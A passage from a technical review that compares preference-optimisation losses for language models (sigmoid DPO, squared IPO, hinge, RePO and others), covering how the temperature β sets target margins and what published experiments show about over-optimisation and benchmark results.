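*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for requiring a gap. It considers a pair of near-synonyms whose scores the model can barely separate. A model that scores the two equally has almost the lowest loss it could achieve on that pair, yet it hasn't learned which is better. Getting close to the lowest possible loss therefore doesn't guarantee a correct ranking unless the loss enforces a gap. But a fixed gap forces the model to score answers differently even when they mean the same thing, so the paper proposes scaling the gap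 with the difference in meaning. The proof concerns a worst case built from a single pair, so it doesn't show how often ordinary DPO training goes wrong in this way.

### Comparing the gradients

The derivative of each loss with respect to ρ shows how strongly training on a pair changes that pair's margin. Training raises the margin when the derivative is negative and lowers it when the derivative is positive. The values below are for β = 0.1.

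| Margin ρ | Sigmoid | Squared | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −0.088 | −50 | −0.1 |
| 0 | −0.050 | −10 | −0.1 |
| 5 | −0.038 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 20 | −0.012 | +30 | 0 |

The shape of each column matters more than its size, because the shape shows how strongly one pair affects the update compared with another in the same run. The squared loss has values hundreds of times larger, but multiplying a whole loss by a constant makes little difference when optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients.

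The hinge loss pushes a pair's margin up just as hard at −20 as at 0, while the sigmoid loss pushes 1.8 times as hard at −20 and the squared loss 5 times as hard. At a margin of 20, the hinge loss does nothing, the sigmoid loss still pushes the margin up at about a quarter of its strength at 0, and the squared loss pushes it down at three times its strength at 0.

A pair's margin can keep growing past the hinge's threshold, where the pair no longer contributes a gradient, because all pairs share the model's parameters. For example, if the model learns from other pairs to avoid rambling, the margin will also grow on every pair where the rejected response rambles. The squared loss penalizes this extra growth, while the hinge loss does not. The penalty keeps the model closer to the reference, but it can also undo something useful that the model learned from other pairs.

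*Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (2026), a paper on ranking that does not study language models, compares five losses, including these three. Of the five, only the squared hinge, max(0, m − x)², has a gradient that is proportional to the shortfall when x is below the threshold m and zero when x is above it.

### What the reference model does to the threshold

Cho's 2024 blog post *Continued musing on DPO* examines a hinge loss without the constant 1. When the reference model has its usual weight, this loss is max(0, −βρ). Every margin starts at 0, so the loss starts at zero and the model learns nothing, which is why Liu and colleagues' version needs the 1. The original DPO loss starts at 0.693, not close to zero as Cho suggests.

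Cho also points out that the reference model sets a different requirement for each pair. With the constant restored, the loss reaches zero when

log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) ≥ log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x) + 1/β.

In the earlier example, the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −112 and the rejected one −100. At β = 0.1 the required gap is −12 + 10 = −2, so training on the pair stops while the rejected response is still about 7 times as likely as the chosen one. SLiC-HF's ranking loss would continue training until the chosen response's log-probability was higher by 1. If the two numbers are swapped, SLiC-HF's ranking loss is zero from the start, but the version with a reference model requires a gap of 22, which makes the chosen response about 3.6 billion times as likely as the rejected one. The reference model thus lowers the required gap for pairs it ranks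 wrongly and raises it for pairs it ranks correctly.

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about the sigmoid loss, which they treat as a soft version of a margin loss whose target can be negative. They prove that the DPO loss can fall while the model still favours the rejected response, and they propose extra constraints to prevent this. They present this as a difference between DPO and RLHF, but acknowledge that even the ideal RLHF model sometimes favours the rejected response, as Chen and colleagues had found.

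### RePO

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, strip the loss down to a hinge alone. They use no reference model, no supervised term and no β. Their margin is the difference in average log-probability per token:

M = log π(y_w|x) / |y_w| − log π(y_l|x) / |y_l|,

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. The loss is max(0, γ − M), and the threshold γ, between 0 and 1, is the only setting specific to the loss. Averaging over tokens makes even a small threshold demanding. If both responses are 200 tokens long, γ = 0.4 requires a total gap of 80.

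RePO builds on SimPO, a 2024 method that applies a sigmoid loss to the same per-token margin. As SimPO's β grows, its gradient weight approaches that of the hinge loss, which is 1 when the margin is below the threshold and 0 when it is above.

Wu and colleagues claim that this step filters out easy pairs and so reduces overfitting. In a 467-step run with γ = 0.4, the share of pairs past the threshold rose from 48% at step 200 to 58% at step 400. Training made only one pass over the data, so a pair already past the threshold when it was reached never contributed. The model still did well, which suggests that those pairs weren't necessary, but doesn't show that they would have caused overfitting.

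Performance also depended strongly on γ. It rose as γ increased, peaked at around 0.4 to 0.6, and then fell, much as DPO's performance rises and then falls as the KL divergence grows. The hinge therefore still allows over-optimisation, but it gives direct control over how far the margins grow.

The main results are win rates, adjusted for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to general instructions. The two Llama 3 columns differ in which reward model ranked the training answers.

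| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, newer ranking | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | 26.9% | 33.9% | 24.1% | 65.1% |
| DPO | 40.2% | 48.2% | 20.3% | 70.4% |
| SimPO | 43.8% | 55.6% | 30.2% | 72.4% |
| RePO | 46.7% | 57.7% | 30.4% | 73.6% |

SLiC-HF also uses a hinge but trails DPO in three of the four columns, so the hinge alone can't explain RePO's scores. Comparing RePO with SimPO is more informative because they use the same margin, and RePO leads by 0.2 to 2.9 points. Wu and colleagues also applied a hinge to DPO's own margin, which raised its score from 48.2% to 50.3% on Llama 3 with the newer ranking and from 70.4% to 73.8% on Gemma 2, but Liu and colleagues had earlier found the hinge about a point worse. Both papers report small differences, and they used different models, data and judges.

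The maths scores vary much more. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the original Llama 3 model scored 68.7%. After training on the first set of rankings, DPO scored 49.8% and SimPO 50.7%, while RePO scored 66.5% and SLiC-HF 66.6%. (The paper's commentary describes RePO's score as lower than SimPO's, but its table shows the opposite.) With the newer rankings, DPO scored 73.0% and SimPO 71.3%, both ahead of RePO's 69.4%. The hinge methods lost less accuracy on the first set of rankings, but switching to the newer set also eliminated the loss for DPO and SimPO.

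*SLIME* (2026) multiplies a hinge by a sigmoid, so that the push fades as the gap grows and stops at the threshold. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) gives each response its own hinge. One raises the chosen response's log-probability until it is far enough above the reference model's, and the other lowers the rejected response's until it is far enough below. This loss can't reach zero unless the chosen response has itself become more likely, a condition that no loss based only on ρ can impose.

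## What does the temperature β do in each loss?

In the RLHF objective, β weights the penalty on KL divergence from the reference model. The three preference losses have no KL term, so β only multiplies the margin and thereby determines how large the margin must get before training on a pair slows, stops or reverses.

| β | Sigmoid: margin at which the push is a fifth of its starting strength | Squared (IPO): target margin | Hinge: threshold |
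|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 220 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

A larger β keeps the margin smaller in all three losses, but the same β corresponds to a different margin in each. In the sigmoid loss, β determines only the margin at which the gradient becomes small, not one at which it reaches zero.

Changing β also leaves the relative weight of the reference model unchanged. Cho writes the margin in the DPO loss as β times the trained model's log-odds between the two responses, minus γ times the reference model's. DPO requires γ to equal β, so raising β from 0.1 to 1 multiplies both terms by ten.

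### One family of losses

In *Generalized Preference Optimization* (GPO), Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) write all of these losses as the average of f(βρ), where f is a convex function that slopes downwards at zero. They take f from older work on classification, so the family also includes losses that nobody had yet used for preference training. The table gives the slope and curvature of each f at z = 0, where z = βρ.

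| Loss | f(z) | Slope f′(0) | Curvature f″(0) | Ratio of curvature to slope, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid (DPO) | log(1 + exp(−z)) | −1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − z)² | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Exponential | exp(−z) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(z))² | −1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

(The Savage loss is not actually convex, since it curves downwards when z is below about −0.7.)

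Tang and colleagues prove that β is the weight on a KL penalty at the global minimum of any of these losses. Fitting a reward model using f, then finding the best policy for that reward with a KL penalty of weight β, gives the same policy as minimising f(βρ). But each f fits a different reward. For a single pair with a unanimous label, the squared loss is minimised by a reward gap of exactly 1, the hinge loss by any gap of 1 or more, and the sigmoid loss by no finite gap. A shared β therefore gives KL divergence the same weight in each loss, while the rewards are on different scales.

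Training starts at ρ = 0, where a Taylor expansion approximates the loss:

f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βρ + ½ f″(0)β²ρ².

The middle term lowers the loss as the margin grows, because f′(0) is negative. The last term penalises a large margin in either direction. Together they are smallest at

ρ = 1 / ( |f″(0)/f′(0)| × β ).

Near the start of training, a loss f behaves approximately like a squared loss with regularisation strength |f″(0)/f′(0)|·β. The ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)| is 1/2 for DPO's sigmoid loss and 1 for the squared loss, so DPO needs twice the β to regularise as strongly as the squared loss at this stage.

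GPO's squared loss has its minimum at a margin of 1/β, whereas IPO's is at 1/(2β), so β = 1 in GPO is equivalent to β = 0.5 in IPO. Under IPO's convention, DPO's β must be four times IPO's for the expansion of the sigmoid loss to have its minimum at the same margin. At β = 0.1, for example, that minimum is at 20, compared with IPO's target of 5.

The expansion quickly becomes inaccurate as βρ increases from 0. At βρ = 1, its slope is −0.25, close to the sigmoid loss's −0.27. At βρ = 2, its slope is zero, while the sigmoid loss still has a slope of −0.12. At βρ = 4, its slope is as steep as at βρ = 0 but positive, so it pushes the margin down, while the sigmoid loss still pushes it up slightly.

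The expansion fails for the hinge loss from the beginning. The hinge is a straight line around zero, so its curvature there is zero and the formula implies no regularisation. Its gradient does drop to zero at 1/β, but the derivatives at zero don't reflect that kink.

Tang and colleagues therefore also examine how the losses behave at large margins. The sigmoid, exponential and Savage losses keep increasing the margin, but with a shrinking gradient. The hinge, squared hinge and squared losses stop increasing it or push it back down, which should keep the model closer to the reference at a given β. Results on the three-action bandit problem from the IPO paper fit this. At β = 1, only policies trained with the first three losses ended up always choosing the winning action.

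### Small margins do not guarantee a small KL divergence

The expansion penalizes the average of ρ² over pairs in the dataset, but KL divergence is an average over answers the trained model writes, which may be very different from the answers in the dataset.

For example, suppose the reference model gives answers A and B 49.5% each and answer C 1%, and the dataset only compares A with B. Training could lower A and B to 5% each and raise C to 90%. The margin between A and B would still be 0, so no loss based on ρ would change, but the KL divergence would be about 3.8.

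Tang and colleagues show that if both answers in every pair came from the model in training, a gradient step to lower the average of ρ² would point in the same direction as a step to lower the KL divergence. (Their equation omits a factor of 2, which changes the size of the step but not its direction.) DPO and its variants use a fixed dataset, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

In a toy problem, Tang and colleagues take a reference distribution with three humps and let training only shift it sideways. The samples come from a different three-humped distribution. The average of ρ² and the KL divergence are both zero when there is no shift, but the average of ρ² also has local minima far from that point. Gradient descent could settle in one of them while the KL divergence remained large. The usual argument for DPO relies on what happens at the global minimum, which training may not reach.

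They then measured both quantities while training a language model to summarise text with the squared loss. The two stayed low and rose together when β was large, but when β was small, the margins grew quickly and became a poor predictor of the KL divergence.

Even where the KL divergence and half the average of ρ² agreed, Tang and colleagues describe the KL divergence as varying an order of magnitude more. It went from about 0.3 to 30, while half the average of ρ² went from about 0.03 to 3. Both grew a hundredfold, so I would not read much into the tenfold difference in absolute terms. The breakdown at small β is better evidence that β controls KL divergence only loosely.

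### GPO's experiments

Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model to judge summaries and used it to relabel the whole training set, so that its preferences became the ground truth for comparing the losses. They then trained much smaller models with each of the six losses, at a range of β values and two learning rates, for 20,000 steps. (The appendix gives the size of the smaller models as 700 million parameters in one place and 110 million in another.) Every 2,000 steps, they used the judge model to compare each model's summaries with those of a fixed opponent.

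All six losses showed over-optimisation. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. The curves looked similar and peaked at about the same win rate and KL divergence. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 points near 50%, so small differences between the losses could have gone unnoticed.

The best β did differ between losses. For each β, Tang and colleagues estimated the best achievable performance as the 90th percentile of the win rates recorded during training. By this measure, the squared and squared hinge losses peaked near β = 1 and most of the others near β = 10. Tang and colleagues also remark that β near 1 seemed best overall across training for the sigmoid loss, but they don't reconcile this with the peak near 10. At β = 0.01 the sigmoid runs easily drifted far from the starting model and got worse, while β = 100 kept them too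 close to it to improve much.

Theory only partly predicts these differences, although Tang and colleagues say that it does predict them. The expansion implies a factor of 2 between the sigmoid and squared losses, not 10. It also gives the exponential loss the same strength as the squared loss, but at large β the exponential's KL divergence was closer to the sigmoid's. The hinge loss, with a ratio of zero, fell in the middle. The losses' behaviour at larger margins fits these results better than their curvature at zero does.

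At small β, the choice of loss made little difference to the KL divergence. This makes sense if βρ stays close to zero, because every loss is then nearly linear and weights all pairs about equally.

A second experiment used the original human labels, with PaLM 2 judging 2,000 summaries. Almost every loss did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and their peak performance was again similar. For most losses, the best β was at least ten times smaller than in the first experiment, even though the task was similar, so a β tuned in one setup may not suit another.

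### What happens as β approaches zero

If β balances human preferences against the reference model, varying it should move the trained model between the two. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, argue that DPO and IPO do this badly. With a very large β, both losses keep the model at the reference, as they should. With a very small β, Hu and colleagues want the model's probabilities to match people's preferences: if two thirds of people prefer A to B, A should be twice as likely as B. They prove that neither loss approaches this, and both instead put all the probability on the most preferred answer.

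Their test problem has three answers, with ideal probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the reference model is uniform, the dataset records the true preference rates, and training reaches the exact minimum. The formulas for the two solutions then give these probabilities for the best answer:

| β | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

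In this example, DPO reaches the ideal distribution at β = 1 and then moves past it, while IPO comes very close to it at about β = 0.21. Both losses therefore have a suitable β, but the values differ and neither is at the end of the range.

The RLHF objective also leads to the single best answer as β approaches zero, because only the reward remains. The complaint is therefore about that objective, which DPO and IPO inherit. How much it matters depends on whether we want a model to always give the most popular answer or to vary its answers in line with the spread of opinion.

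DPO's ideal solution does not depend on the reference model when each pair has only one label, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that trained DPO models can still stay closer to the reference at a larger β. They attribute this to constraints on training, such as stopping early and penalising large weights. In practice, then, β matters mainly because it changes how far the model gets before training ends.

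Hu and colleagues also object to using the same β for every prompt. If the reference model already has the ideal probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on some prompts, DPO at β = 1 would change them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. They prove, under mild assumptions, that any loss of this type that improves the model on prompts where the reference is poor must also move it away from the ideal on prompts where the reference was already right.

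Their alternative, EXPO, has two separate parts. In one version, these are a sigmoid loss with β = 1 and no reference model, and a supervised loss on answers sampled from the reference model. Up to a constant, the supervised loss equals KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence with the two models swapped, so its weight does control how strongly training penalises moving away from the reference model. Models with 2.8 billion parameters trained this way beat those trained with DPO and IPO on dialogue and film reviews, as judged by GPT-4. But EXPO replaces the whole loss, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour at small β.

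### Adjusting β during training

Another way to avoid using one β for everything is to keep the DPO loss and let β vary. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, found that the best β depended on how different the two responses in a pair were. They used Anthropic's dialogue data, where paired responses are often similar, and a second version that kept the chosen responses but replaced the rejected ones with the output of a 2.8-billion-parameter model.

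On the original pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. On the pairs with a wider gap, raising β tended to help. Wu and colleagues infer that easily separated pairs make overfitting more likely and need a larger β. That may be right, but the chosen and rejected responses in the wider-gap pairs also came from different sources, so the model could have learned to tell the sources apart rather than what makes an answer good.

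Their method sets β afresh for each batch:

β = [ 1 + α(M − M₀) ] × β₀.

Here β₀ is the usual setting, typically 0.1, and M is the batch's average margin multiplied by β₀. M₀ is a running average of M over earlier batches, and α, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly β responds to the difference between M and M₀. With α = 0.5, a batch whose M is 1 above the running average gets β = 0.15, so the push on its pairs fades sooner. M depends on the model being trained as well as the data, so it measures how well the model already separates the pairs, which is not quite the same as how informative they are.

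The method also discards about 20% of each batch, preferentially keeping pairs whose margins are close to average. This filtering helped more than changing β for a 410-million-parameter model, but less for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, changing β alone raised the win rate from 26.2% to 27.2%, filtering alone to 29.0%, and both together to 30.2%. For the larger model, changing β alone raised it from 51.5% to 55.2%, filtering alone to 53.4%, and both together to 57.1%.

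Setting a separate β for each pair worked worse than using a fixed β or setting one per batch. With 40% of the data from the wide-gap set, ordinary DPO won 29.2% of comparisons, compared with 34.9% for DPO with a per-batch β and 16.8% with a per-pair β. Wu and colleagues found that per-pair values widened the spread of margins and so amplified the effect of outliers.

Another possible danger is that, with α = 0.5, the formula as written gives a negative β to any pair whose scaled margin is more than 2 below average. Training would then push that margin down further. The average margin over a batch rarely falls that low.

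Wu and colleagues also applied the method to IPO and reported a 17.9% improvement in its win rate on the dialogue data. On AlpacaEval 2, the method raised the length-adjusted score of a DPO-trained Llama 3 8B from 40.4% to 43.4%. These gains are about as large as many of those reported for new losses, so it is important to control for β when comparing losses.

### Sums, averages and shared settings

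A published β can be ambiguous even when the loss is clear. The original IPO and DPO formulas sum log-probabilities over a response's tokens. Some code divides this sum by the number of tokens, which changes the scale of the margin and so the effect of a given β.

At β = 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5. For two responses of 200 tokens each, if the code sums log-probabilities over tokens, the target is a total margin of 5. If it averages them, the target is 5 per token, or 1,000 in total. With averaging, β would have to be 20 to give the same target as summing does at β = 0.1.

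The averaged target is also extreme in itself. If the reference model gives the chosen response an average log-probability of −1 per token, that average can rise by at most 1. The remaining 4 needed to reach the target would have to come from making the rejected response's tokens about 55 times less likely each, on average. A run at β = 0.1 would probably never reach the target, so the target would barely restrain training. When responses differ in length, no single conversion factor works, because averaging also changes how much each token counts.

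Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* told readers who wanted to use IPO in TRL, Hugging Face's training library, to install the main development branch because of a discrepancy. IPO results from that period are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version of the code produced them.

Libraries also make it easy to change the loss without adjusting β. Mintlify's *DPO Trainer*, a copy of TRL's documentation, lists the sigmoid, hinge and IPO losses as values of one setting and uses β = 0.1 in its example. It does explain that β is the reciprocal of the margin in the hinge loss. Twinkle's *DPO Loss*, the documentation for another training library, also lists all three losses under one heading with β = 0.1. At that value, changing one word in the configuration replaces the DPO loss, which has no target, with the IPO loss, which has a target of 5 if the code sums log-probabilities over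 tokens.

In *Aligning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, the Hugging Face engineers Tunstall and Beeching recommend testing β from 0.01 to 1. Hugging Face compared DPO, IPO and KTO (a method that does not need paired answers) on two starting models, testing each method at 0.01 and at every tenth from 0.1 to 0.9. This is much fairer than picking one value, but the steps have uneven effects. With summed log-probabilities, IPO's target falls from 50 to 5 between the first two settings and only from 0.63 to 0.56 between the last two. Steps of a constant ratio, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, would cover the range better.

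Comparing losses at one shared β is therefore unsound. Suppose DPO and IPO both run at β = 0.1 and DPO drifts further from the reference. At a margin of 5, IPO has reached its target, while DPO still pushes the margin up at about three quarters of its starting strength. The extra drift could occur because DPO's sigmoid loss has no target margin, or because β is too small for that loss. Multiplying DPO's β by four would match the two losses only near the start of training. To tell which explanation is right, researchers need to tune β for each loss or compare the models at equal KL divergence. Tang and colleagues compared them at equal KL divergence and found nearly the same curve for every loss.

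## Do IPO and the hinge loss overfit less in practice?

IPO's theoretical advantage shows up only weakly and inconsistently in language models. At the same β, IPO tends to stay closer to the reference model than DPO. In some experiments the quality of its answers also declined less late in training, but in another they got much worse. When researchers tune β separately for each loss, IPO and DPO usually perform about equally well. The hinge loss gives results that are hard to distinguish from DPO's.

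Most of these experiments test Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' argument only indirectly. If the argument is correct, DPO's margins on the training pairs should keep growing as the model sees those pairs again, without a matching improvement on new pairs. A direct test would train with each loss for many epochs (passes over the data) and compare margins on the training pairs with margins on held-out pairs. Researchers rarely do this. They usually judge the finished model's answers, and sometimes those of checkpoints saved during training. Judging checkpoints can reveal over-optimisation, but answers can get worse for reasons unrelated to large margins, and large margins may do no harm.

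### Over-optimisation curves from 2024

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tests DPO, IPO and the hinge loss, each with seven values of β, by training open Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. Each run made one pass over the data, and GPT-4 compared the model's summaries with those in the dataset at four points during training and at the end.

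With all three losses, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. In the 6.9-billion-parameter runs that allowed the most drift, quality peaked after only 25% of the data, then declined while the KL divergence kept rising. The model had not yet trained on any example twice, so repetition cannot explain the decline.

DPO and the hinge loss performed about the same. IPO seemed less prone to over-optimisation and ended with a lower KL divergence at the same β. At 6.9 billion parameters, it showed little or no over-optimisation. This is the best evidence from the early language-model experiments that IPO has a real advantage.

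But some of the difference may come from the scale of β. The researchers write IPO's loss as (βρ − 1)², the same form as in GPO, so near the start of training it regularises about twice as strongly as the sigmoid loss. We would therefore expect IPO to have a lower KL divergence at the same β. The stronger regularisation could also explain why IPO over-optimised less, since fewer of its runs may have drifted far enough for quality to fall.

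Model size mattered under every loss. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further at a given β, began to over-optimise almost immediately and performed much worse than the two larger models. The researchers report similar over-optimisation with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and with Anthropic's dialogue data.

They then fitted the win rates with a formula that Gao and colleagues had used for RLHF:

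R(d) = d × (a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence.

Here a and b are constants estimated from the data. The curve rises until d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula. The fit therefore confirms the rise and fall, but it doesn't show that direct methods and RLHF over-optimise for the same reason.

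Training statistics did not show when quality was falling. For all three loss functions, among models of the same size, neither training loss nor accuracy at ranking preference pairs was clearly related to win rate.

The models over-learned length, among other things. DPO tends to make answers longer because people often prefer longer ones. Adding a length penalty to training for the 2.8-billion-parameter model changed the curve's shape, but the curve still fell at high KL divergence, perhaps more steeply. Weaker models relied on length much more than stronger ones.

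The researchers' explanation for over-optimisation applies to DPO, IPO and the hinge loss. Because a preference dataset covers a tiny fraction of the answers a model could write, many different models achieve the same loss on it, and some of them put high probability on answers outside the dataset. In a toy problem with a single preference pair, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair.

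### Fresh summaries at every step

IPO had a clearer lead in an experiment from *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024). Training was online, meaning the model wrote two new summaries for each prompt during training. A separate 3-billion-parameter model estimated the probability p that the first summary was better, and the loss counted the pair in both orders, with weights p and 1 − p.

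Calandriello and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model with five values of β between 0.1 and 10. They saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, up to 30,000, and chose the best combination of checkpoint and β for each loss. They then repeated each of these settings with three random seeds and had PaLM 2 compare the results on 2,000 prompts for every pairing of seeds.

PaLM 2 rated IPO's summaries better than DPO's in 60.8% of comparisons (standard deviation 3.8 points across the nine pairings) and better than the hinge loss's in 60.8% (standard deviation 2.5 points). DPO and the hinge loss were nearly even, with DPO's summaries rated better in 49.3% of comparisons.

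This lead is substantial, but it is not evidence about overfitting, because choosing the best checkpoint hides any later decline. The experiment also lacked the conditions that are supposed to make DPO overfit. The pairs were always new, and the labels were probabilities, so DPO's ideal margin was finite whenever the label probability p was below 1.

IPO's lead may instead come from a property that Calandriello and colleagues prove for online training. The average IPO update is the same as the update from self-play with a KL penalty, which trains a model to write answers that people prefer to its own. Online DPO does not generally have this property.

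The best β was 1 for IPO, 5 for DPO and 10 for the hinge loss. DPO's best β was five times IPO's, close to the factor of four implied by Tang and colleagues' expansion. For a summary preferred 80% of the time, the ideal margin is 0.30 under IPO at β = 1 and 0.28 under DPO at β = 5, so tuning brought the two losses to nearly the same target. The hinge loss's best β was the largest in the sweep, so a larger value might have improved it.

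### Zephyr-7B before and after tuning

Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, tested whether DPO overfits and whether IPO resists overfitting. They started from Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, and used 5,240 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each pair had a human label and a label from GPT-4 Turbo. Training lasted two to three epochs, so the model saw every pair more than once.

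They evaluated checkpoints on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions on which GPT-4 rates a model's answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr scored 6.75 before preference training. The table gives average scores over four runs with the human labels.

| Share of training completed | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, tuned β | IPO, tuned β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.64 | 6.67 | 6.97 | 6.92 |
| 50% | 6.74 | 4.68 | 6.92 | 7.06 |
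| 75% | 6.73 | 5.87 | 6.98 | 6.95 |
| 100% | 6.72 | 5.48 | 7.18 | 7.11 |

At the default β, IPO got much worse and DPO barely changed, the opposite of what would follow from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' argument. The same happened with GPT-4 Turbo's labels, where IPO fell from 6.58 to 5.13 while DPO rose from 6.81 to 6.99. After tuning, both losses improved on Zephyr, and their final scores differed by only 0.07.

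The paper contradicts itself about whether DPO overfits. Its abstract states that DPO does not overfit with either set of labels, but its results section reports overfitting on human preferences at the default β. The evidence for overfitting is weak, since DPO's score fell by only 0.02 between the halfway point and the end of training, too small a change to mean much on 80 questions.

Tuning covered 11 values of β from 0.001 to 0.9. DPO did best at 0.00625, a sixteenth of the default 0.1. Devanathan and colleagues do not give IPO's best value, but the training losses suggest that it was above the default, unlike DPO's. IPO's loss always starts at 1/(4β²), which is 25 at β = 0.1 and 1 at β = 0.5. In the default run, it fell from 25 to 14.8 over the first quarter of training. In the tuned run, it was 0.58 at the same point, which would be a similar proportional fall if β was 0.5.

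DPO's tuned run had much larger margins than the default run and produced the better model, which fits poorly with the theory that large margins are harmful. If every pair in a run had the same margin, the tuned run's final training loss of 0.219 would correspond to a margin of about 225, and the default run's 0.031 to a margin of about 35.

IPO's collapse is also hard to explain if the code summed log-probabilities over tokens, because the target margin at β = 0.1 would then have been only 5, and IPO should have changed the model less than DPO did. Averaging over tokens would explain the collapse, because the target would then have been 5 per token. Devanathan and colleagues do not state which version they used. If they averaged, the collapse shows the effect of a far too large target, not an inherent weakness of the squared loss.

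When trained on random subsets of the dataset at the default β, IPO did worse with every increase in human-labelled data.

| Share of pairs used | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, tuned β | IPO, tuned β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.82 | 6.93 | 6.96 | 6.88 |
| 50% | 6.90 | 6.69 | 7.18 | 6.72 |
| 75% | 6.54 | 6.30 | 7.04 | 6.98 |
| 100% | 6.72 | 5.48 | 7.18 | 7.11 |

The paper claims that neither loss had a consistent relationship with data volume, but IPO's scores at default settings fall with each increase in data, including with GPT-4 Turbo's labels. More pairs also mean more training steps, so this is probably the same deterioration that appeared in the checkpoints. With a tuned β, IPO's best score came from the full dataset, but DPO scored higher at every volume.

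Two larger datasets gave mixed results at the default β. On UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 prompts with answers rated by GPT-4, DPO scored higher than IPO at all four dataset sizes. On 100,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, IPO scored higher at three of the four sizes, but on the full set it scored 6.20 to DPO's 6.44. With either loss, every model trained on the Stanford data scored below the original Zephyr.

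Devanathan and colleagues did not set aside any Chatbot Arena pairs for validation, so they could not measure whether margins or losses on new pairs were diverging from those on training pairs. They also appear to have picked the best β using the same MT-Bench questions they reported results on, which would make both tuned scores somewhat too high.

### Giving every method the same tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned each of eight preference methods over a similar grid of at least six values of β and four learning rates. The methods included DPO and IPO but not the hinge loss. In each experiment, all eight started from the same supervised fine-tuned model.

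For the summarisation test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with each method, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with reference summaries for 500 posts. DPO won 91.2% of the comparisons and IPO 91.4%, a difference of one post. Most of the other methods also won more than 90%, so the task was probably too easy to distinguish between good methods.

For the harder task of following general instructions, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests with answers judged by a language model. The supervised model won 2.6% of comparisons, DPO 19.0% and IPO 19.1%, with confidence intervals of nearly two points either way for DPO and IPO. When they repeated the experiment with Mistral 7B, IPO had the highest length-adjusted score of the eight methods on AlpacaEval 2.

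These results make the collapse on Zephyr look like a problem with β. They also give IPO no general lead over a well-tuned DPO.

The clearest difference was between pairwise and pointwise methods. DPO, IPO and the hinge loss are pairwise, meaning that the loss depends on the gap between the two responses. A pointwise loss scores each response separately, so it pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down even when the gap is already large. With the 8-billion-parameter model, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones on Arena-Hard. If the type of loss made no difference, the pairwise methods would take the top four places by chance one time in 70. Results for the 3-billion-parameter model were less clear.

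Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity on raising or lowering the scores of all answers to a prompt together, which doesn't change their ranking. Even if that explanation is wrong, the sigmoid and squared losses are both pairwise, which is consistent with their nearly equal results.

Like Calandriello and colleagues' experiment, this comparison uses each method at its best setting. That is the right way to find out which loss can produce the best model, but it doesn't show which loss's results degrade less when someone trains for too long or chooses β badly. A finite target might matter most in those cases.

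### Five seeds on school maths

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of all three losses. Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open model already tuned to follow instructions, using 20 variants of DPO with five random seeds each. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K. After three epochs, Li tested each model on 1,319 other GSM8K problems.

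The runs used the same data, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. Li used the published default settings for each loss, including β = 0.1 for DPO and IPO, without tuning them. The table shows some of the results.

| Variant | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
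| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Hinge | 49.9% | 2.4 | +0.1 | 0.945 |
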